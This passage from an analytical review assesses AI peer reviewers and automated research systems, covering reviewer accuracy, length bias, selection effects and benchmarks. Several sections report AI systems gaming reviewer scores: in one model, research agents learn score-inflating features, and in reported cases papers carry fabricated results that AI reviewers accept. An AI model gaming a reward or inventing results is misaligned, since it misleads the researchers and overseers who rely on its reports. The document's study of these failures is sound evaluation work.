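The limit of five criticisms has a larger effect on the comparison. Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, but it probably helped them on this measure. A reviewer limited to five points will leave out typos, while a human reviewer who lists them lowers their own percentage of good criticisms. The top-rated human reviewers made about ten criticisms per paper, compared with GPT-5.2's four. The scientists rated 544 of the human criticisms good on all three points, and 259 of GPT-5.2's. When they compared whole reviews,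 they judged the top-rated human's better on 51.4% of papers and GPT-5.2's equal or better on the other 48.6%.

The limit may also have kept the AI reviewers from making more good criticisms. Kim and colleagues later raised it from 5 to 15 for a reviewer running on GPT-5.4. The reviewer then made about twice as many criticisms and found 42% of the good human ones instead of 27%, while the share of its own criticisms rated good stayed at about 95%. But those ratings came from an AI judge that seems to be lenient. On nearly the same papers, the judge rated 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms good, while experts rated 60% good. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 53% and 50%, so the judge's leniency seems to vary by model.

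The models may also have been trained on the published papers, which appeared between 2020 and 2025, and on their public reviews. Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' websites during the test, but that can't remove what a model has already learned. In nine comments, the scientists complained that an AI reviewer had relied on evidence published after the manuscript.

### Typical faults

The scientists wrote 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common complaint, made 54 times, was that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing all the fitted parameters and software needed to reproduce its result. The expert agreed that these were missing, but explained that CERN keeps them internally and that no physicist would expect the authors to release them.

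Another 46 comments described demands as too harsh or outside the scope of the paper. In 37 cases, the AI reviewer claimed that something was missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air quality in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript explained that correction in eight lines and an equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the agents' limited memory. An agent that has read the paper, its supplement and its code may have to summarise the earlier material to make room for more, and details get lost. The scientists also complained that the three AI reviewers repeated each other (28 comments) and that their reviews were vague or wordy (24).

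The AI reviewers were often better at laborious checks. The scientists praised the AI reviewers' statistical and methodological rigour 45 times and their inspection of the code 28 times. GPT-5.2 found that a paper on neural networks for quantum physics described its central formula in two inconsistent ways, and used the code to show why the difference mattered. The expert called this impressive and admitted that they don't regularly read code because it takes so long.

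### How much the criticisms overlap

Early studies judged AI reviews mainly by how much they overlapped with human ones. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found an overlap of 30 to 40% with GPT-4, which was encouraging for the time. But overlap doesn't indicate whether the shared comments are important or whether the remaining ones are wrong.

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison, this time counting two criticisms as a match only if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. By this stricter standard, one AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and a second human reviewer raised 25.8%. The AI reviewer was much more likely than the second human to comment on the same part of the paper (64.2% against 43.8%), but it often made a different complaint.

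Of the AI criticisms, 26% matched nothing in any of the human reviews. The scientists rated 82% of these correct, compared with 84% of the criticisms that did match. The unmatched criticisms were somewhat less likely to be highly significant. A test of overlap would count all of them as failures, including the correct ones.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than expected because they often make the same points. If three AI reviewers each found 27.1% of the human criticisms independently, together they would find 1 − 0.729³ ≈ 61%. Together they found 46.3%.

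Kim and colleagues found a 21% overlap between two AI reviewers and about 3% between two human reviewers, but these figures exaggerate the difference. They are shares of all possible pairs of criticisms, and longer reviews create many more pairs. If two reviewers each make four criticisms, and each criticism has exactly one match in the other review, 4 of the 16 pairs match, or 25%. With ten criticisms each, the share is only 10%. Given the average lengths of the reviews, the published figures correspond to at most about 88% of an AI reviewer's criticisms having a match in another AI review, and about 30% for human reviewers. The AI reviews are still much more alike, but by a factor of about three rather than six or seven.

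### The AAAI-26 trial

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of AI reviews on actual submissions to AAAI, another large AI conference, in autumn 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, in addition to the human ones. The system examined the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate steps, with tools to run code and search the literature. It then criticised and revised its draft. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

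Authors and committee members could then rate individual reviews, human or AI, by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses. The AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria, including these five:

| Criterion | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points not considered before | +0.61 |
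| Suggests improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |

The AI reviews did worse on the other three. Respondents thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues (a difference of 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 46.6% that it had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

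The average ratings of human and AI reviews come from different mixes of authors and committee members. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and committee members gave the rest. Biswas and colleagues report that authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, so the results for each group are more informative than the combined ones. Authors also had a reason to resent the human reviews, because only those came with scores that could get their paper rejected. Everyone knew which reviews were AI-generated, and participation was voluntary.

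### Longer reviews look better

People's ratings of reviews also depend on length. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented a randomised experiment on this at the NeurIPS session *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). He and his colleagues lengthened real conference reviews without adding useful information. They repeated the paper's abstract, wrote out the scores the reviewer had already selected on the form, and announced what each section would contain. They then randomly gave researchers either the original or the padded version to rate.

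The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.73 for the originals. On five-point scales, padding raised the ratings for coverage by 0.83 points, constructiveness by 0.37 and substantiation of claims by 0.31, although it hadn't changed any of these qualities.

Length alone can raise a review's ratings, which is a serious problem for studies that ask people which review they prefer, because AI reviews tend to be long. AAAI respondents complained about the length of the AI reviews but still rated them 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. Padding alone raised ratings for coverage, a similar quality, by more than that. Length is a less convincing explanation for the AI reviews' higher ratings for identifying technical errors, because readers can partly check those. It is also less of a problem in Kim and colleagues' study, where scientists rated one criticism at a time,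 although each AI criticism came with quotations and commentary that may have made it look better supported.

At the same NeurIPS session, Shah reported that authors rate positive reviews of their papers more highly than negative ones. A system that praises every paper could therefore do well in a survey of authors. A fair preference study needs reviews of similar length and tone, and judges who have read the paper and have no stake in its acceptance.

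### AI against well-paid reviewers

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, took more care over length. They used 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on a draft before they submit it to a journal. The service pays its reviewers well and asks them to read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. These reviewers should be harder to beat than unpaid conference reviewers with several papers due at once.

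In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each manuscript, one using only the paper and the instructions given to the human reviewers, and the other using a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews overall and in seven areas, including methods, framing and sources. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it came out ahead both times.

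EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 rated the AI review with web search above the expert review in 132 of 134 pairs, and that its ratings were inconsistent in the other two. In the separate areas, King and Worthington put the AI review ahead in 87 to 100% of pairs. In an audit of the reviews written without web search, 57 of 1,039 assessed AI claims (5.5%) were incorrect, compared with 152 of 956 human claims (15.9%).

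This one-sided result might reflect the judge's bias more than the quality of the reviews, since language models may prefer text written by other models. King and Worthington tested this in several ways. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage when the comparison included only reviews of similar length, and when a model rewrote the human reviews in an AI style. Length and style therefore can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 also preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it had the full manuscript.

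Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs of reviews without knowing which review in each pair was AI-generated, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. This supports GPT-5.5's verdict, but the editors had not read the manuscripts. They could tell which review was clearer, more specific and more constructive, but they had little way to notice that a criticism was wrong or that both reviews had missed the main problem. With only 30 judgments, the true share could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

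The audit of incorrect claims fills part of this gap, but it counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so it would usually miss a mistaken claim about the wider literature. In Kim and colleagues' study, where experts in the subfield read the papers, 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were incorrect or unclear, compared with 5.5% here, although the studies differed in model, field and definition of an error. Those experts also preferred the best human review slightly more often than not. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than GPT-5.2 and may be a better reviewer, but the different kind of judge could also explain much of the contrast.

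*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) lists further objections. The papers were almost all quantitative, the editors may not have been experts on the papers' topics, and a language model wrote the criteria for the comparison. Dolan describes the criteria as rapidPeer's own evaluation areas, so the last objection may be less serious than it sounds. King also directs the institute that developed rapidPeer, which is a potential conflict of interest, although rapidPeer's reviewers did worse in the comparison.

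King and Worthington did not examine whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI reviews. Their test also doesn't show whether an AI reviewer can decide which papers to accept, because rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a journal's standard. Results from other journals are mixed. Dolan describes a study of 119 *BMJ Open* manuscripts in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria.

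### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers who insert an error into a paper know at least one thing that a good review should mention, so they can test reviewers without having to decide whose review is better. Liu and Shah did this with short papers in 2023, and Shah and colleagues did it with a full paper at a leading machine learning conference. They wrote three versions of the paper, each with a different major error in one of its main contributions, and collected 79 reviews through the conference's normal process. GPT-4 consistently found one of the three errors, sometimes found another when the prompt directed it to the right part of the paper, and never found the third.

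Later tests are much larger because language models also plant the errors. Biswas and colleagues had a model make 783 changes to papers accepted at AAAI-25, each creating one problem, and checked whether the AAAI-26 system's review mentioned it. For comparison, they also had a model review the papers with a single prompt:

| Type of planted problem | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
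|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

Examining the paper in several steps clearly helped, but the system still missed more than a third of the problems. The final review also omitted some problems that the system had found. The step devoted to significance identified 53% of the significance problems, but only 45% appeared in the review.

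*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, mostly at Sakana AI, October 2026) also takes into account how much an error matters. A model mapped each of 257 conference papers as a network of claims, evidence and methods. An error in a main claim has distance 0, an error in something that directly supports a main claim has distance 1, and so on. A model then rewrote one passage at each distance to contradict the rest of the paper, which gave 1,164 altered papers. Reviewing systems found fewer of the errors that were further from the main claims. This may mean that the systems are better at finding errors that matter more, but contradictions of main claims may also be easier to spot, for instance because papers repeat those claims several times.

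OpenAI's o3 judged whether each review had found the planted error. It almost never credited a review with finding an error that wasn't there, but it recognised only 86.8% of genuine detections in a check, so the measured detection rates are probably somewhat too low. The planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, because human raters thought that 34% of a sample of 50 didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

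A more basic difference is that a planted contradiction conflicts with other parts of the paper, while a real mistake usually doesn't, because the authors believe it and write the rest of the paper to match. To find a false assumption or an unsuitable experiment, a reviewer often needs to know something that isn't in the paper. A high score on planted contradictions is therefore good evidence of careful reading, but weaker evidence of expertise.

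These tests also favor long lists of complaints, because a review gets credit for mentioning the planted error and loses nothing for false or trivial criticisms. Kim and colleagues' benchmark uses real criticisms from human reviewers, and it measures both how many of the good ones a model finds and how many of the model's own criticisms an AI judge approves. GPT-5.4 found only 27% of the good human criticisms, but the judge approved 94% of the criticisms it made. Claude Opus 4.7 found 39%, and the judge approved 71% of its criticisms. Reaching the human ceiling, which Kim and colleagues consider far above these results, would require one reviewer to find everything that a whole panel found. No human reviewer is likely to come close to that either, since a second human reviewer raised only about a quarter of a colleague's criticisms.

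## What happens when automated research is scored by such a reviewer?

Builders of automated research systems use reviewers' scores to measure how good a system's papers are, to choose among its papers or ideas, and to train a model, with the score as the reward. A reviewer that is accurate enough for measuring can still be a poor guide for choosing, and can be harmful when used for training.

### Why errors matter more for choosing and training

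Suppose a system writes papers whose true quality averages 4 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The reviewer's score is the true quality plus a random error, which also has a standard deviation of 1 point. This reviewer is good enough to measure the system because the errors mostly cancel out, and the average score of 100 papers will typically be off by only 0.1 points. A reviewer that overrated every paper by the same two points could still be used to find which of two systems was better.

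Now suppose the builder keeps only the paper with the highest score:

| Papers written | Expected score of the top-scored paper | Expected true quality of that paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 5.8 |

Half of the gain in score is luck, because the top-scored paper is usually both better than average and overrated. In general, the share of the gain that is real is

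q² / (q² + e²),

where q is the standard deviation of quality and e is that of the errors. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, only a fifth of the gain would be real. The best-scored of 100 papers would then have an expected score of 9.6 and a quality of 5.1. Choosing by score still helps, since 5.1 is better than 4, but the winning score is far too high. A second reviewer whose errors are independent would give a fairer estimate.

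Training adds a further problem, because the system can change its papers to suit the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer overrates any paper with a large table of extra experiments by one point, and 10% of the system's papers have such a table. This raises the average score by only 0.1 points. But if the score is the reward, the system can learn to put the table in every paper, which raises the average by another 0.9 points without improving the research. Averaging several reviews by the same reviewer model wouldn't remove this error.

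Tests on past conference papers can't reveal this problem, since few of their authors wrote for an automated reviewer. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, concludes that such tests can overestimate a reviewer's reliability once authors can query it and adapt. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, warns that the reviewer usually belongs to the same model family as the model that wrote the paper. In The AI Scientist, for example, OpenAI models such as o1 write the manuscript and OpenAI's o4-mini reviews it.

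### Do The AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models?

Yamada and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with models released between 2023 and 2025 and had its own reviewer score the papers. Papers from newer models scored higher, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). They write that this "strongly implies" that future versions will be substantially more capable.

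Each point in this trend is the average of only a few papers. There are six per point for the version of The AI Scientist that writes its own code from scratch (two write-ups for each of three ideas) and three for the version that starts from human-written code. The published p-value is below 0.00001, but an R² of 0.517 across the plot's 13 or so averages would give a p-value of about 0.006. The calculation must therefore have treated individual papers or reviews as separate observations, although several came from the same model. The trend would probably survive a stricter test, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published p-value suggests.

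The evidence on computing budgets has a similar weakness. Yamada and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 run 4, 8, 16 or 32 experimental steps per paper and found that larger budgets led to higher scores. They wrote six papers for each budget, again from three ideas, and had the reviewer score each paper five times. They calculated the error bars as if the 30 scores were independent. If the five scores for a paper are nearly the same, the error bars should be about 2.2 (√5) times as wide. The runs with smaller budgets, however, reused parts of the same experiments, which makes the comparison between budgets fairer.

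Newer models very likely write better papers, since they are much better at programming. But they also write more polished text, and the reviewer's scores can't separate the two improvements. The developers themselves read papers from four older models. They thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were the best and GPT-4o's second best, and wrote that the reviewer's scores validated this. The scores put Claude first in all three research areas the developers tested, but GPT-4o is second in only one and slightly behind DeepSeek Coder in the other two.

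These averages also leave out every idea that never became a paper. GPT-4o turned 43 of 154 ideas into a finished paper, while DeepSeek Coder finished 79. A system that doesn't finish its harder ideas could get a better average score than one that does.

### Comparing systems with different reviewers

Scores depend heavily on the reviewer. CycleReviewer, the trained model described earlier, gave ten papers from the first version of The AI Scientist an average of 4.31, and three human experts gave the system's papers an average of 3.6. *FARS* (2026), which describes a rival research system, reports that Stanford's paperreview.ai gave 71 of The AI Scientist's papers an average of 2.29. The samples differ, but the two-point gap between the automated reviewers' averages is larger than the difference between a typical rejected paper and a typical poster at ICLR.

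FARS's developers also collected 282 expert reviews of 140 of the system's papers. The experts' average score was 3.23, and 11.4% of the papers reached 6. The developers describe the experts as "markedly stricter" than the automated reviewer.

*Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) compares four systems more fairly by giving them the same 15 proposals and having several AI models review the 60 resulting papers. The scores therefore don't depend on differences in topic or on a single reviewer, but they could still reflect any biases the reviewing models share.

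Comparisons with human papers need a large enough human sample. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that papers by a Google research system averaged 7.5 with an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer and 5.7 with Stanford's reviewer, above the averages for accepted ICLR 2026 papers. But the ICLR sample has only five papers. Their averages were 6.8 and 5.2, with margins of error of about 2.0 and 0.9 points, so the system's lead could easily be chance. Both reviewers would have accepted only three of those five papers.

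### The workshop test

Yamada and colleagues also submitted three of The AI Scientist's papers for human review, with the organisers' permission, at an ICLR 2025 workshop on deep learning ideas that had not worked. The workshop's reviewers assessed 43 papers and knew that some were AI-generated, but not which ones.

One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33. This put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

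The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so it would have accepted about two of three typical submissions. It accepted one of the system's three, but with so few papers, that result is consistent with almost any acceptance rate for the system.

People also chose which papers to submit. For the successful one, the team selected one of 25 ideas, one of 8 experimental attempts and one of 24 write-ups, checking whether the idea suited the workshop, the code worked and the formatting was correct. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this selection the system would still have produced the same paper, along with many others and at a higher total cost. That is true, but the score of 6.33 is for a hand-picked paper, so it is little guide to the quality of the system's average paper.

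The automated reviewer rejected all three submissions when given its usual conference prompt. After the team recalibrated the prompt for a workshop, the reviewer accepted only the paper that the workshop would have accepted. This is weak evidence that the reviewer can pick out the better papers, because picking one of the three at random would give the same result a third of the time. Yamada and colleagues also don't say whether they settled on the new prompt before they knew the human scores.

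The human reviewers missed serious problems too. The team inspected the code behind the successful paper and found that about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data. The paper also described its method unclearly, which led one workshop reviewer to think that it constrained the network's hidden states. The code actually applied the constraint to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the input symbols. The team judged one of the three papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

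### Three AI reviewers at one conference

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required an AI system as the main author of every paper and used AI reviewers to choose which papers advanced. Its organisers describe the results in Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed all 253 complete submissions, using the same prompt and a scale from 1 to 6:

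| Reviewer | Average score, all 253 papers | Average difference from the human expert, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The organisers had calibrated the prompt on ICLR papers, adjusting it to maximise the correlation between the models' scores and human averages. But correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores, so this couldn't ensure that the three models used the scale in the same way. The models also disagreed considerably about which papers were better, as their scores correlated with each other at 0.48 on average.

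The 79 papers with an average AI score of at least 4.0 went on to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The published figures suggest that these experts gave much lower scores. Gemini could give at most a 6, and its scores differed from the experts' by an average of 2.73 points. If nearly all of those differences were overratings, the experts' average was at most about 3.3. Selecting papers for high AI scores would be expected to produce a gap like this, although the experts may also have been harsher in general. No experts scored the other 174 papers, so the data can't show how many good ones the AI reviewers rejected.

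Gemini called one submission "a groundbreaking paper that is technically flawless". The human reviewer suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the favourable results. The AI reviewers were more useful for spotting inconsistencies. In one case, all three flagged that a paper's abstract didn't match its content.

The organisers also ran a separate program that searched the web for every cited work. It flagged at least one possibly invented reference in about 56% of the submissions. The organisers accepted 48 of the 253 papers, based on both AI and human reviews.

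### Training on a reviewer's scores

CycleResearcher, a model that writes machine learning papers, learns from the scores that CycleReviewer gives it. Weng and colleagues first trained it to imitate 12,696 published papers, and then repeated the following steps:

1. CycleResearcher gets the reference list of a recent paper and writes three new papers based on it.
2. CycleReviewer scores each one, and the score becomes the reward.
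3. Training makes the highest-scored paper more probable and the lowest-scored one less probable.

For a winning paper w and a losing paper l, training minimises

−log σ( (β/|w|) log p(w) − (β/|l|) log p(l) − γ ) − λ log p(w),

where p is the probability that the model gives to a paper, |w| and |l| are the papers' lengths, and β, γ and λ are constants. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first term pushes the two papers' probabilities apart, and dividing by length keeps longer papers from having an automatic effect on the comparison. The last term keeps the model close to text that it already writes well. When Weng and colleagues removed it, the papers became repetitive and their average score fell from 5.36 to 4.91, so the reviewer did penalise obviously bad writing.

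CycleResearcher doesn't run experiments. Weng and colleagues state openly that they had it make up its results to save time. The reward therefore can't depend on whether an idea works. The model can raise its score only by proposing more attractive ideas, planning more convincing experiments, writing better text or inventing more plausible numbers.

Training CycleResearcher on the reviewer's scores raised its papers' average score by only 0.24 points, from 5.12 to 5.36. Selection had a much larger effect, raising the average to 7.02 when Weng and colleagues had CycleResearcher write 100 papers and kept the one with the highest score. CycleReviewer produced all of these scores, so the same model was used for both the reward and the evaluation.

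Three experts in language processing then read papers selected in this way:

| Papers | CycleReviewer's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher, without selection | 5.36 | not measured |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |

CycleReviewer rated the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted papers, while people rated them 1.6 points below. This real system shows the same pattern as the invented example. However, the two comparisons use different samples of accepted papers, and the human average for ICLR 2024 comes from the conference's own reviewers, who may have been more lenient than the three experts. The selected papers may still be better than average, but the experts did not score any unselected ones.

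*MLReplicate* (2026) also had people read papers written by automated research systems. The readers found CycleResearcher's papers fluent, but noted contradictory claims about speed and references to content that didn't exist. They found made-up or unsupported experimental content in the output of all four systems that reached this stage, so the problem isn't limited to systems that invent results by design.

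A system can also use a reviewer to improve one paper repeatedly, without training a model. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) describes a system, ARIS, that ran more than 20 experiments overnight, removed claims it couldn't support and raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5. New experiments and more careful claims should make a paper better, so part of this gain is probably real. Scoring the drafts with a reviewer that took no part in the revisions would show how much.

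### Papers without real experiments

A reviewer that reads only the paper can give a high score to a paper with convincing false results. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this with AI-generated papers that reported experiments nobody had carried out. OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 reviewed them, and the researchers set the acceptance threshold using real ICLR 2025 papers.

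Under the more lenient of two acceptance thresholds, the reviewers accepted between 49% and 82% of the fabricated papers, depending on the type of paper. The abstract gives the 82% figure. Under the stricter threshold, which matched ICLR 2025's acceptance rate of 32%, they accepted between 32% and 67%, so the fabricated papers did at least about as well as ordinary real ones.

The models often gave accepting scores to papers they had flagged for integrity concerns. Depending on the type of paper, o3 flagged 26% to 51% of papers and still gave 26% to 52% of those an accepting score. The AI Scientist's current reviewer runs on o4-mini, which flagged at most 8%. Explicitly asking the models to look for fabrication helped little, and their accuracy at detecting it was barely better than chance.

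Jiang and colleagues did not give the papers to human reviewers, who might also have believed many of them. The reviewing models are from 2025, and newer ones may be better at spotting fabrication. But a better model can't solve the whole problem, because a paper with invented results may contain no contradictions. A reviewer needs access to the code and data to check whether the experiments took place.

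### What newer systems use besides review scores

Several 2026 projects therefore check the research behind the paper. *FactReview* (2026) describes a reviewer that looks up references and runs code to test individual claims before writing its review. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that Stanford's reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation" and supplements it with human inspection and AI reviewers that can see the code and other files.

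*VeriLoop* (2026) uses fixed rules, instead of a model's judgment, to check whether the numbers in a paper match the recorded evidence. In 18 runs without known errors, the rules wrongly flagged 0.69% of the numbers. The share of real errors they catch in new runs is still unknown. In the same project, a Claude Sonnet reviewer missed naturally occurring errors in which calculations divided by the wrong number.

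Besides review scores, Nam and colleagues report results on 107 research problems from recent publications. Their system beat the best published result on 86. Better wording might raise a review score but can't raise these results. A programming trick could, so Nam and colleagues reran the code, looked for violations of the task's rules, compared each method with its implementation and checked all 1,814 references. They report no problems. The system's own developers did this audit, but it covered things no reviewer could check from the papers alone.

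In the largest experiment with this kind of checking, 936 AI agents run by 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies for twelve weeks. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that the agents linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Of the 62 agents in the laboratory that started the experiment, 20 openly corrected mistakes in their own studies before publishing them. In Maier's summary, the agents checked each other's work reliably when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) likewise describes the research as rigorous but still in need of human guidance.

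Before any research system starts, *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) takes an existing paper and sets a list of claims that the system has to establish. A language model still does the grading, but a system can't earn points by choosing an easier question. But a system that discovered something better than the original paper might get little credit for it.

In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), the developers checked and edited a paper produced with their system, then submitted it to ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, which accepted it for a talk. The acceptance is therefore evidence about researchers working with an AI system rather than the system alone.

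Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton instead used human judges in what it calls a "shadow evaluation". An AI system gets the research question of a paper recently submitted to NeurIPS, and the paper's authors judge the system's attempt. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Nature Portfolio article, the team tried this with two papers. The system ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each.

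The authors gave the two attempts 2 and 1 out of 6. They may have favoured their own approach to the question, and two papers are a very small sample. Some experts also thought that a better-designed system around the same model would have avoided some of the problems. But the authors knew the problem far better than a typical reviewer, and the system had done the practical work well. It ran hundreds of experiments in a few days and noticed when it had made up results. It also used software to simulate peer review, but the resulting reviews of its work were too lenient. It settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't backtrack when its method failed, and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little.

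## Does matching reviewers' scores show a grasp of significance, or of reviewing conventions?

An automated reviewer's scores could agree with people's for two reasons. The significance hypothesis is that the model can partly predict how much a result will matter to later research and scores the paper accordingly. The convention hypothesis is that the model has learned which features reviewers reward, such as several datasets, recent baselines and a clear list of contributions. Its scores then reflect a paper's importance only to the extent that those features do. Most models probably do some of both, so the useful question is how much each contributes.

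The hypotheses make different predictions about some papers:

| Papers | If the model grasps significance | If the model has learned conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that reviewers misjudged | Later successes score higher than other papers with the same human scores | The model repeats the reviewers' mistakes |
| Papers alike in form but unlike in later influence | The influential ones score higher | Both kinds score the same |
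| Papers from fields with other conventions | Most of the model's skill carries over | The model loses most of its skill |

### Why agreement with scores can't decide

Let T again be the opinion that a paper's reviewers share, let S be the paper's significance, and let s be the correlation between them. Then

T = s × S + √(1 − s²) × C,

where C is the part of the shared opinion that has nothing to do with significance, and T, S and C all have variance 1. Suppose s is 0.4, which the NeurIPS data below make plausible. Three invented reviewers would then get these results when compared with the average of four first-round scores at ICLR 2026:

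| Invented reviewer | Correlation with the human average | Correlation with significance |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only significance (S) | 0.27 | 1 |
| Knows only conventions (C) | 0.63 | 0 |
| Knows the shared opinion (T) | 0.68 | 0.4 |

In Fichtl and colleagues' test on ICLR 2026 papers, GPT-5 scored 0.62, about what a reviewer with no sense of significance could score. A reviewer with perfect foresight would score 0.27, slightly below an additional human reviewer's 0.29, and would look mediocre.

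In general, if a model's scores correlate with T at m, their correlation with significance can lie anywhere in the range

ms ± √((1 − m²)(1 − s²)).

For m = 0.9 and s = 0.4, the range is −0.04 to 0.76. As m approaches 1, the range shrinks towards s, so the scores of a model that agreed perfectly with reviewers' shared opinion would correlate with significance exactly as strongly as that opinion does. To learn more, researchers have to compare the scores with later outcomes.

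### What human scores predict

Cortes and Lawrence made such a comparison for papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014. Seven years later, they looked up the citations of all 414 accepted papers and of the 680 papers they could find online among the 1,264 rejected. They measured citation impact as log₁₀(1 + citations), which keeps a few very highly cited papers from dominating the result.

| What the reviewers rated | Papers | Correlation with citation impact |
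|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 |
| Overall quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Potential for a major impact (yes or no) | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | 414 accepted | 0.25 |

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. But part of the contrast follows from the selection itself. The conference accepted about a quarter of the papers, mostly those with the highest scores, so the accepted papers' scores differ little from each other. If selection reduces the standard deviation of the scores to a fraction u of its original value, a correlation of ρ among all papers becomes

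r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

among the selected ones. If scores are normally distributed and the conference took exactly the top quarter, u is 0.49 for the accepted papers and 0.73 for the rejected ones. The 0.22 among rejected papers then implies a correlation of about 0.29 among all papers, which would shrink to about 0.15 among the accepted ones.

The observed correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Selection therefore explains less than half of the gap between 0.22 and 0.05, and chance could just barely explain the rest. The true effect of selection is uncertain because area chairs didn't follow the scores exactly. Rejected papers with higher scores may also have found better venues afterwards, which would have brought them more citations.

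The 0.29 correlation is for average scores, which contain noise. In the same experiment, the averages of two separate committees correlated at 0.55, so an average correlates with the committees' shared opinion at about √0.55 = 0.74. Dividing 0.29 by 0.74 gives about 0.4, the value of s used above. This estimate treats citations as a measure of significance, although they miss effects such as adoption in industry.

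Surprisingly, reviewers' confidence predicted citations better than their quality scores did. Part of the reason is again selection, which narrows the range of the quality scores much more than that of the confidence ratings. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then find easier to use. Reviewers may also be more confident in popular subfields, where papers have more potential readers. Either way, a model could predict citations fairly well from a paper's clarity or topic without being able to tell whether the result is important.

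Reviewers also missed some very influential work. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

### Do model scores predict citations better?

In December 2025, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, compared nine open models with human reviewers on papers mostly from ICLR and NeurIPS. For a subset of these papers, they also had citation counts and other measures of influence from a public database:

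| Measure | Correlation with human scores | Correlation with model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in the first five years | 0.14 | 0.21 for the best model |
| Novelty | −0.10 | 0.04 to 0.10 for most models |
| Conventionality | −0.13 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
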